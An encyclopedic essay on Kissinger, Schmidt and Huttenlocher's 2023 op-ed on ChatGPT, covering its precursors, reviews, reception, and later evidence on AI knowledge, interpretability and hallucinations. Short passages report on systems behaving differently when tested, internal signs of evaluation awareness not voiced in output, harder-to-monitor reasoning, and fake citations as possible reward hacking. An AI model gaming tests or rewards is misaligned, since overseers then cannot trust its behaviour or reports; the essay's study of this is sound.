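# Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" (2023)

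## The op-ed, the writings behind it and its reception

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher published the essay *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in the Wall Street Journal on 24 February 2023. They argued that generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in large amounts of data, would change human thought in a way nothing had since the printing press.

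Kissinger, who was 99, had served as US national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, was dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The three had already written *The Age of AI* (2021) together, and the op-ed applied the book's argument to ChatGPT, which the public had just begun to use.

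OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the op-ed appeared, and more than a million people signed up within days. It ran on a large language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of text, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback so that it would converse and avoid offensive replies. In February 2023 it gave no citations, its training data ended at a fixed date, and it sometimes made up facts. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected developers to connect it to fresh information soon. Some of their complaints therefore concern ChatGPT as it was then, and others machine learning in general.

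Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that others could test and teach, whereas generative AI delivers results without showing how it reached them, and so increases people's knowledge but not their understanding. They feared that fluent, authoritative-sounding answers would encourage people to stop checking, to lose skills they no longer practised, and perhaps to defer to the machine in an almost religious way. They also expected the cost of the best models to leave control with a few companies and states, at least until older models grew cheaper, and asked what would become of democracy. Their remedies were mostly cultural: training in how to question a machine, changes in teaching, moral leadership, and strong norms rather than legal enforcement.

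### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument began with Kissinger alone. Around 2015 he nearly skipped a conference session on AI, a subject outside his usual concerns, but stayed because the speaker described a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Some months later the program, AlphaGo, was beating the world's best players. Kissinger arranged informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, and in 2018 he published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in The Atlantic.

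In "How the Enlightenment Ends" (2018), Kissinger called the printing press the invention that had most altered modern history, because it allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine. He thought AI might bring even more sweeping change, and he raised three worries. First, AI might misread instructions for lack of context, as when the chatbot Tay, designed for friendly conversation, began producing racist replies. Second, it might do what people asked and still change how they think. His example was Go, which people had played partly for its lessons about life, while the program's only purpose was to win. Third, it might reach correct results that it could not explain, an idea the op-ed later developed into its claim about knowledge. Kissinger added that technology had spread the Enlightenment's philosophical ideas, but that AI had arrived without a philosophy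 to guide it. He proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

Schmidt and Huttenlocher joined Kissinger as co-authors in 2019 with *The Metamorphosis*, also in The Atlantic. They said the three had been meeting for three years, since before Kissinger's solo essay. The joint essay extended the argument to military affairs and private life. It argued that arms control requires rivals to disclose what they have, while keeping an adversary ignorant of a new AI system is itself an advantage. It also warned that children and lonely old people might grow attached to digital assistants that cannot return the feeling. The three compared AI to the oracle of Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret for themselves. Their practical ideas included auditing AI systems, keeping a human involved in reading X-rays, and programming assistants to refuse philosophical questions. They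 also claimed, as Kissinger had not in 2018, that the revolution was "unstoppable" and that anyone who tried to halt it would only leave the future to bolder people.

*The Age of AI* followed in November 2021, with a companion essay in the Wall Street Journal, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*. The essay gave the most concise statement of the thesis that AI ends the primacy of human reason because it detects aspects of the world that people miss, sometimes by methods they cannot follow. Its examples were the chess program AlphaZero, the antibiotic halicin and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. The authors recommended a "middle course" between deferring to AI and resisting it, and again asked for a national commission, now with members from many fields.

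Much of the op-ed is thus older than ChatGPT. Its points about the printing press, unexplained results and the lack of a guiding philosophy had all been made by 2018. The new material came partly from the authors' own questions to ChatGPT. They asked whether it could predict the future, and it answered that it could not. They asked for a short essay on arms control in Kissinger's manner and got a plausible opening paragraph. Asked about Russia's role in European stability, it balanced contradictory information in under a minute without seeming to hold an opinion. When they asked for references to Kissinger's writings on technology, it invented most of them. These few prompts were only illustrations, but they changed what the authors were prepared to say. In 2021 they had written that GPT-3's prose met Alan Turing's standard of behaviour indistinguishable from a human being's, whereas in 2023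 they gave as much room to a model's errors as to its fluency.

The tone also darkened. In 2019 the three had insisted that AI is neither malicious nor kind and has no intentions of its own, but in 2023 they asked what would happen if "an element of malice" emerged in it. In 2021 they had taken a middle course; now they asked, more anxiously, whether people could learn quickly enough to challenge the machine or would have to submit. They compared the danger to mass obedience to 20th-century ideologies. They also worried about who would control the expensive models, a concern the earlier essays had hardly mentioned. They no longer called for the national commission that Kissinger had wanted since 2018.

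### Reviews of *The Age of AI*

Critics of the book raised objections about what the authors stood to gain and about whether they were right, often in the same review. Both kinds of objection carried over to the op-ed.

The most forceful criticism of the three men's interests came from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the technology industry, in The American Prospect (2021). Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the Pentagon and in March 2021 recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI, mainly because of China. Whittaker and Suchman read the book as a companion to the commission's report. They argued that it presented large technology companies as national infrastructure too important to regulate or break up, and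 that its proposals would send money to those companies and to AI programmes at leading universities. Huttenlocher's college at MIT had opened with a $350 million gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Schmidt had also just launched and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation that he modelled on one Kissinger had led in the 1950s to argue for higher military spending. Doug Henwood added in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, for The Nation, that Schmidt still owned about 1 per cent of Google's stock.

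Whittaker and Suchman also found product placement in the book. Most of its examples came from Google or companies Google had bought, while Microsoft was represented by its racist chatbot Tay and Facebook by its faulty content moderation. However, Kissinger had already built his 2018 essay on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Tay before Schmidt put his name to any of these texts, though the two men had been talking for some time by then.

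The authors' interests do not settle whether their claims are true. Those interests matter most where readers have to take the authors' word for something, such as the cost of a model or the futility of slowing AI down, and least where anyone can check. The op-ed only partly fits the critics' account. Its preference for norms over legal enforcement would suit a technology company, but it also warns that commercial motives will crowd out long-range thinking and that control will be concentrated among a few, which would not obviously suit such a company.

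Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI policy, criticised the book's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, for Issues in Science and Technology. He praised Kissinger's 2018 essay as remarkable but complained that its scepticism was missing from the book. He found technological determinism there instead, in the view that AI will advance, that people will not know what it has learned, and that those who hold back are timid or negligent. He thought the authors had avoided the debate on how to validate results that nobody can replicate. They proposed licensing systems by testing them, but a capable system might pass the test and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions. He also objected to their use of Immanuel Kant, who recognised the limits of human knowledge but told his readers to have the courage to use their own understanding.

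Rotenberg was right about the change, but it came earlier than he implied. The sentence he quotes from the book about ceding the future to the courageous had appeared almost word for word in the 2019 essay, so the shift dates from when Kissinger began writing with co-authors. Henwood thought Rotenberg had slightly overstated his case, because some of Kissinger's gloom remains in the book. More of it had returned by the 2023 op-ed, whose call for "concerted skepticism" towards AI's answers is closer to what Rotenberg wanted than anything he found in *The Age of AI*.

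Henwood himself complained that the authors had accepted the promoters' claims as fact. He argued that AI's skill at chess or Go may reveal more about those games than about AI, which still could not drive a car safely through Brooklyn. He also pointed out that editors had assembled GPT-3's Guardian article, which its admirers liked to cite, from the best parts of eight attempts. For decades, he wrote, a few successes had raised hopes for benefits that never quite came. ChatGPT's release eleven months later weakened that last point, but not his point about showing only the best results, which the authors' own experience with invented references tends to support.

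Other reviewers found the book thin. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, wrote that it used a string of philosophers to introduce banal statements about policy, and that it demanded limits on AI without explaining how to set them. Publishers Weekly called it a "stolid and unimaginative primer". A reviewer for Air University Press, by contrast, found it fascinating. The most prominent favorable review was *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye for Project Syndicate. Nye accepted the main thesis and tried a text generator, which turned a few words into a plausible false news story about him in less than a minute. This made him wonder what such tools would do in the last days of an election. But he too wished the book had said more about how people could control AI at home and abroad. Because both an admirer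 and a hostile reviewer made this complaint, it is probably fair, and the op-ed does little to answer it.

### Reception of the op-ed

Early praise came from readers who already shared Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's concerns. A blogger who had written about the inscrutability of AI seventeen years earlier called the piece "wonderfully thought-provoking" in *ChatGPT and the Ascendance of Alien Cognition* (2023). Two days after publication, Roger Berkowitz, who heads the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, recommended it in *The New Human-Machine World* (2023). In his summary, he wrote that knowledge was becoming unknowable to humans again, as it had been when it belonged to God, and that people would be at its mercy unless they merged their brains with computers. The op-ed does not propose such a merger. In June, Soliman (2023) defended Kissinger in *Henry Kissinger's Latest Intellectual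 Conquest* against the suspicion that he was merely attaching himself to a fashionable subject. In the full text in The National Interest, Soliman also judged the three men's case compelling.

Gizmodo, a technology news site, ran the most thorough mockery under the headline *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions*. Its writer called the authors "the AI Stooges", reminded readers that ChatGPT could not do elementary arithmetic, and noted reports that Schmidt had invested in military AI start-ups. Most of this is about the authors themselves. The full version on Gizmodo Australia makes one substantive objection, that engineers can explain ChatGPT perfectly well as a language model that predicts likely answers from a great deal of data. The op-ed gives the same explanation. Its authors said it was unknown how a trained model stores and retrieves what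 it has learned, and a description of the training does not explain that. The Gizmodo writer fully conceded one claim, that chatbots could worsen people's tendency to over-rely on automated systems.

Policymakers noticed the op-ed quickly, with Schmidt's help. On 8 March 2023 he testified before a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace. She urged people to read the op-ed, though she described it as an excerpt from the book, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's hearing *Advances in AI* (2023). Schmidt listed it among four resources for members in his *Written Testimony* (2023). He also repeated the Kissinger experiment, asking ChatGPT for an opening statement in his own voice, and found the result mostly accurate and "remarkably convincing". Mace had already read out an opening statement that ChatGPT had written.

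Schmidt's remarks to the members differed from the op-ed on cost and on China. He said a large model cost $100 million to $200 million to build, whereas twelve days earlier he and his co-authors had written that the biggest cost more than $1 billion. The difference matters because their forecast of concentrated power depends on cost. He also described the contest with China as his primary focus and a national emergency, while the op-ed does not mention China.

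Teachers also used the op-ed. One made it into a handout for AP Language, an advanced English course in American high schools. In October 2023, computer science students at Grinnell College in Iowa read it alongside an essay on Eliza, a 1960s chatbot to which users attributed feelings, and posted their reactions under *Reading for Wednesday October 4th*. Many agreed with it. One had seen people in class leave critical thinking to ChatGPT. Another objected that the authors treat human thought as something mystical, and asked why only humans should be capable of holistic judgments. That student worried more about who would own the technology, and compared those owners to the medieval Church before printing. Coursework comments are weak evidence of influence, but the students addressed the argument more directly than most of the press coverage did.

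Published letters and sustained scholarly replies to the op-ed are hard to find. The best counterweight is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), by the linguists Chomsky and Roberts and the AI researcher Watumull, which the New York Times published on the day of the House hearing. The essay never mentions the op-ed but takes nearly the opposite view of ChatGPT. Kissinger and his co-authors saw a polymath beyond any group of humans, while Chomsky and his co-authors saw something trivial, "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

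They argue that machine learning can describe and predict but cannot explain. To say that a dropped apple will fall is a prediction, but to say that it would not have fallen but for gravity is to state what could and could not happen, and why, which they call thinking. A program can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round, so they argue that its predictions will always be "superficial and dubious", and that even the successful ones amount to pseudoscience. They thought a program might well take the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, but they did not report testing it on ChatGPT. They printed a conversation in which ChatGPT declined to take a moral position on making Mars habitable, and they took its neutrality for moral indifference.

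Despite their different tones, both essays hold that ChatGPT does not understand in the human sense, and both treat explanation as central to science since the Enlightenment. They disagree about whether a correct result that nobody can explain counts as knowledge. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher think it does, and they worry that such results will be good enough to rely on. Chomsky and colleagues disagree, and their concern is that people will mistake these results for science.

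### Kissinger's death and *Genesis*

Kissinger wrote and spoke about AI so often through 2023 that Fortune (2023) suggested his warnings about its dangers might become part of his legacy. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with Graham Allison for Foreign Affairs, he returned to the military questions he had raised in 2019, asking among other things whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence or let small groups make deadly viruses. He died in November 2023, aged 100.

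Kissinger wrote his last book, *Genesis* (2024), with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, who took Huttenlocher's place. Eleanor Runde, thanked in the op-ed for her research, is named on the title page. According to The Washington Times (2024), Mundie and Schmidt finished the book after Kissinger's death, so it is hard to say how much of the final text is his.

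*Genesis* repeats the op-ed's claim about obedience almost unchanged. It warns that AI may bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" because people cannot follow how it reaches its conclusions. Publishers Weekly quoted that phrase in its review. The publisher's summary, in Hachette Australia's notice of the book, lists the loss of independent judgment and a test of humanity's relationship with the divine among its themes. It also promises a course between blind faith and unjustified fear, much like the middle course of 2021.

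*Genesis* departs from the op-ed on the place of human beings. In 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted machines to "remain objects" and described humans as uniquely capable of holistic judgment. According to The Washington Times, *Genesis* says that people must prepare to no longer be in charge of the Earth. A second report in The Washington Times (2024) adds that people might have to consider biological engineering to avoid becoming inferior to machines, and that the book discusses efforts to join humans with computers. Berkowitz had suggested joining humans with computers in passing in February 2023.

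Reviewers were divided much as they had been over the earlier book. Reiss (2025), in The Spectator, felt a foreboding that he compared to the months before August 1914. The reviewer for Library Journal, in *Genesis*, objected that the authors present AI, without persuasive support, as unstoppable and soon beyond most people's comprehension. Rotenberg had made a similar objection three years before. Schmidt continued to press his views in Washington. In April 2025, still chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, he testified at a House hearing on AI's energy needs and American competitiveness, as Iyer (2025) records in *Transcript*.

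## The printing press and the claim of knowledge without understanding

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher discussed the printing press mainly to contrast it with generative AI. Printing, they wrote in The Wall Street Journal, let abstract thought travel quickly and widely. Scholars could repeat one another's findings and share their own, and this "consolidation and spread of information" generated the scientific method, which slowly undermined the medieval, religious view of the world. In their view, print multiplied human thought, whereas generative AI distils it by taking in more text than anyone could read and returning a short answer whose sources and reasons nobody can trace.

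The contrast between print spreading knowledge and AI distilling it is less sharp than it sounds. "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" itself credits print with consolidating information as well as spreading it, and encyclopedias and astronomical tables distilled knowledge long before computers did. But a reader who doubted an encyclopedia could usually find out where an entry came from, so the comparison depends mostly on whether people can trace a result to its source.

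### What printing did

Kissinger was more careful about cause and effect in his 2018 Atlantic article, where he wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread. The op-ed attributes the scientific method to the spread of information itself.

Benzon (2023), in *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment*, objected to the stronger claim that the press created the Enlightenment, which he had encountered in an interview with Schmidt about *The Age of AI* and in a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. He argued that a press can spread thought but cannot create it. He proposed that the intellectual catalyst was instead calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the 13th century. In his account, everyone who follows the procedure gets the same answer, so numbers come to seem independent of whoever does the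 sum, and this prepared the way for theories that different observers could test.

More than four centuries separate the new arithmetic from the Enlightenment, so Benzon has a longer gap to explain than the one he attacks. But his example is relevant to the op-ed in a way he does not mention. Generations of schoolchildren have learned long division and got the right answers with no idea why the method works, which is a modest and very old form of knowledge without understanding.

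About two centuries separate Gutenberg from the Enlightenment. The historian Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, breaks the early part of this period into stages: bulky Bibles in 1450, slim pocket books forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. By 1517 printing was so quick that a London edition of Luther's Ninety-Five Theses appeared seventeen days after the Wittenberg original. The first great upheaval that print helped along was religious. Palmer concludes optimistically that information revolutions are normal and people learn to manage them. Her dates also suggest that nobody in 1455, or even in 1520, could have guessed what printing would eventually do to knowledge. The op-ed appeared three months after ChatGPT, so it may also have been too early to predict what AI would do to knowledge.

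Historians disagree about how much of the change the press itself caused. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print transformed scholarship by making texts uniform and lasting. Astronomers in different cities could work from the same tables, find the errors and publish corrections, whereas scribes had added new mistakes with every copy. The op-ed's account is close to hers. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were far less reliable than she claimed. Piracy was common, and readers had good reason to doubt what they bought. In his view, printers, booksellers and bodies such as the Royal Society in London had to build trust in print over generations.

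If Eisenstein is right, the printing press is a fair model for a technology that changes how people think. On Johns's account, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher have misplaced the cause, and AI's early unreliability looks less exceptional. Print was also unreliable at first, and what mattered was which institutions made it trustworthy.

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Hui (2019) had already replied to Kissinger's 2018 essay by denying that the Enlightenment had ended. He argued that modern technology embodies the Enlightenment's kind of reason, so its acceleration continues the Enlightenment in another form. He also complained that Kissinger treated the Enlightenment as purely intellectual, when it was also a political movement that European ships and weapons had carried around the world. Hui traced the essay's gloom to Oswald Spengler, a subject of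 Kissinger's undergraduate thesis, who thought the West had blundered by sharing its technology with everyone else. Hui agreed that technology now needed new thinking, but he wanted several ways of developing it, rooted in different places and traditions.

Hui makes a good case against Kissinger's title, since machine learning is certainly a product of mathematics and experiment. But a method can come from the Enlightenment and still give its users results they cannot explain, and Kissinger and his co-authors went on to develop this worry.

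### The argument about understanding

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's central argument is that highly complex AI inherently "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", whereas in the Enlightenment the two advanced together. They reason that people trusted Enlightenment science because they could test each step and teach it to others. Generative AI, they write, returns results without such steps, by processes that its own developers cannot describe.

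The first premise overstates how much Enlightenment science explained. Isaac Newton, the Enlightenment's model scientist, gave a law of gravity that predicted the motions of the planets, but he declined to guess what caused gravity. Doctors have often understood even less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. In both cases, people had tested the result thoroughly and could teach others to use it long before anyone could explain it.

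The larger difficulty is that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher conflate three things, none of which follows from the others: verifying a result, explaining how the model reached it, and understanding why it is true. Suppose a model proposes a design for a bridge. Engineers can load-test the bridge without knowing anything about the model. Researchers might trace the model's calculations and still not see why the bridge stands up. An engineer might work that out from mechanics without knowing how the model produced the design. They start from people's ignorance of how a model stores and retrieves what it has learned, and conclude that people will not understand the world. They then say that the truth of AI's results will need "entirely different methods" of justification, which is a point about verification.

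### AlphaZero and halicin

AlphaZero, one of the authors' examples, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its wins made its strength easy to verify. The authors doubted whether people could learn from it, writing in The Atlantic in 2019 that AI systems, "perhaps inherently", struggle to teach or explain their solutions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested something very close to this. For each chess position, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered, then looked for a vector v, using as few activations as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a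 weaker one. Such a vector picks out something the preferred line has more of, and they called it a concept.

Most of these concepts were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

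Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
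| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first set and 24 of 51 in the second. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. With four players and no untaught group for comparison, the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to expect odd moves.

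In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, retreats, and a few moves later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be losing without that weakness. A strong player can check this explanation and teach it. The researchers could not easily put into words why AlphaZero's network groups this position with the others under the same concept, so people came to understand some of the chess better than they understood the program. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had also found many familiar human concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. The word "inherently" looks wrong here, although people had to do a great deal of work to extract the lessons.

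The antibiotic halicin is a weaker example. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the AI had modelled millions of compounds in days and explored "unexplained methods of killing bacteria". The original paper, *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020), describes a more ordinary process. The researchers trained a model on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium E. coli from growing, and applied it to a library of 6,111 existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested the 99 most promising molecules that were not in the training data, and 51 worked. Halicin, which others had studied as a diabetes treatment, ranked 89th in the model's predictions. The four-day screening of 107 million molecules came later and yielded eight other compounds.

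The model had no information about how a drug kills bacteria, so Stokes and colleagues investigated how halicin does it. They failed to breed resistant E. coli in 30 days, so they couldn't use the usual shortcut of checking which genes change in resistant bacteria. Instead they measured gene activity in treated bacteria and found that genes for movement had shut down, a known sign of disruption to the electrical and chemical gradient across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to survive. Halicin grew weaker in more alkaline surroundings, and a fluorescent dye's response was consistent with the drug collapsing the acidity difference across the membrane. They concluded that halicin kills bacteria by collapsing this difference, probably after binding iron.

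The account has largely held up, and a 2026 review, *In silico drug discovery pipelines targeting antibiotic resistance*, still gives it. It may be incomplete, however. Researchers have since bred resistant Staphylococcus aureus by exposing it to halicin for 90 days, which raised the dose needed to stop it from 8 to 64 micrograms per millilitre. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (2024) links the resistance to mutations that may affect protein synthesis and transport, among other functions. Such gaps are normal in pharmacology. In the paper that announced halicin, the researchers had already verified the drug and largely explained how it works, without having to explain why the model had ranked it 89th.

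### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's claim holds up better in mathematics, where they had less to say. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every inference. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the result.

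The proof has been verified about as thoroughly as it could be, but mathematicians do not understand it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that no human has read it through and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett had downloaded OpenAI's earlier Lean proofs and checked their consistency, but admitted that he understood none of them. Alpöge published no explanatory paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure is 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

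This is knowledge without understanding on a scale Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could only imagine in 2023, but for a reason they did not foresee. "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" attributes the lack of understanding to missing steps, and it writes of "testable and teachable" steps as if the two qualities went together. Here every step is available and a computer has tested it, but there is no version that someone could teach.

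The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof this unreadable fails to do what mathematicians want. They argue that a proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because she can in principle follow it herself, and that it also contains ideas others can use. They are right that this one doesn't supply such ideas, but "empty" goes too far. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, with better assurance than refereeing gives most published theorems. The proof also counts against the 2023 view of Chomsky and his co-authors that machine learning could predict but never establish what must be true, since a proof does establish that.

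The proof was only two weeks old in early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether understanding will follow. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued that summer that his field should give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, the work of explaining, refereeing and simplifying. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result should eventually receive "its right proof rather than its first proof". *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* gives some reason for hope. In it, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he is no mathematician, maps the proof's steps across the fields of mathematics and reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. If the mathematics is familiar, the obstacle may be mostly length, and people can shorten proofs, though they may find that this one has no short version.

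### Looking inside the models

The op-ed doubts whether anyone will ever discover the process inside a trained model. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an output. The field has made progress since 2023, but two leading teams have given up their most ambitious goal, at least for now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

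Part of Lindsey's reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In that respect, Claude models have become harder to understand.

The tools have improved too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the words must carry much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, though its output did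 not mention the evaluation. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

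Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated ideas together at random. He and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer made sense. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Understanding individual neurons still falls short of understanding a whole answer.

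Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were right that a full account of how a model produces its output would be hard to get, and nobody has one. But "unknown" is now too strong, because researchers can read parts of the process and sometimes confirm what they read. Chemists did not need a full account for halicin, and a complete account of Claude's workings might not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Such an account matters most when nobody can check the output independently, or when the worry is about the model's own conduct.

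### Breakthroughs and the fabric of reality

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's forecast that breakthroughs in traditional scientific problems had "become probable" has come true, most clearly in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede recount that, before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September 2026 and hundreds of further solutions in October. The forecast was vague, with no date or field, and AI had already transformed the prediction of protein structures when they made it. They also wrote that AI had changed how advanced mathematicians do proofs, which was premature in February 2023. Still, they deserve credit for predicting the direction. According to Zador, as late as October 2026 Tao thought that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050, but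 the proof came five weeks later. The authors had also expected AI to discover most when joined with human reason, and Alpöge did work with Claude, although by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's most extravagant claim is that AI systems, which observe at superhuman speed, may speed up the evolution of reality itself. They based this on the idea that in quantum theory observation creates reality and nothing can be said to exist before measurement. That idea is wrong, because a quantum system has a definite state before anyone measures it, although some of its properties may have no definite value. In the simplest case, the state combines two possible outcomes with weights a and b, and a measurement gives the first with probability |a|² and the second with probability |b|². This rule does not depend on the observer's intelligence.

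Physicists disagree about what happens to a quantum state during a measurement, but the argument fails whichever view is right. A measurement is a physical interaction that a Geiger counter or a photographic plate can carry out. A language model that reads text does not measure a quantum system, and an AI system connected to a detector analyses what the detector has already recorded. Analysing the record faster does not change what happened. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could have made a plainer claim without quantum theory, that people who take their picture of the world from machines will act on that picture and so change the world.

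## Trust in machine answers, lost skills and religious deference

In The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher fear that polished answers will make users overconfident, that overconfident users will let their critical thinking and writing atrophy, and that people who can no longer question the machine will end up obeying it, perhaps with "a resurgence in mystic religiosity". A reader could accept any one of these claims without the next, and the evidence gets weaker with each one.

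### Invented sources

The authors saw these errors themselves when they asked ChatGPT for "six references on Henry Kissinger's thoughts on technology." It listed articles supposedly by Kissinger, all on plausible topics and in plausible outlets. One title was real, though its date was wrong, and the other five articles did not exist. Kissinger was unusually well placed to notice, since most people ask for references because they don't already know what an author has written.

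AI researchers call a falsehood that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that the causes of hallucinations, and ways to control them, had yet to be discovered. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since offered a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

The first part concerns a model's initial training, in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also produce false ones. They prove that, leaving out some correction terms that are usually small,

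error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them.

This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. It matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. The titles and dates of a statesman's occasional articles are much the same kind of fact.

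The second part explains why later training does not fix the problem. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests to penalise errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing is better only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75 per cent. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had asked for much the same result when they wrote that ChatGPT "needs to know and convey what it doesn't know".

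*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related possibility about references. Checking a citation takes a lot of work, so most training pipelines do not do it, and training may then reward a fake citation as much as a real one.

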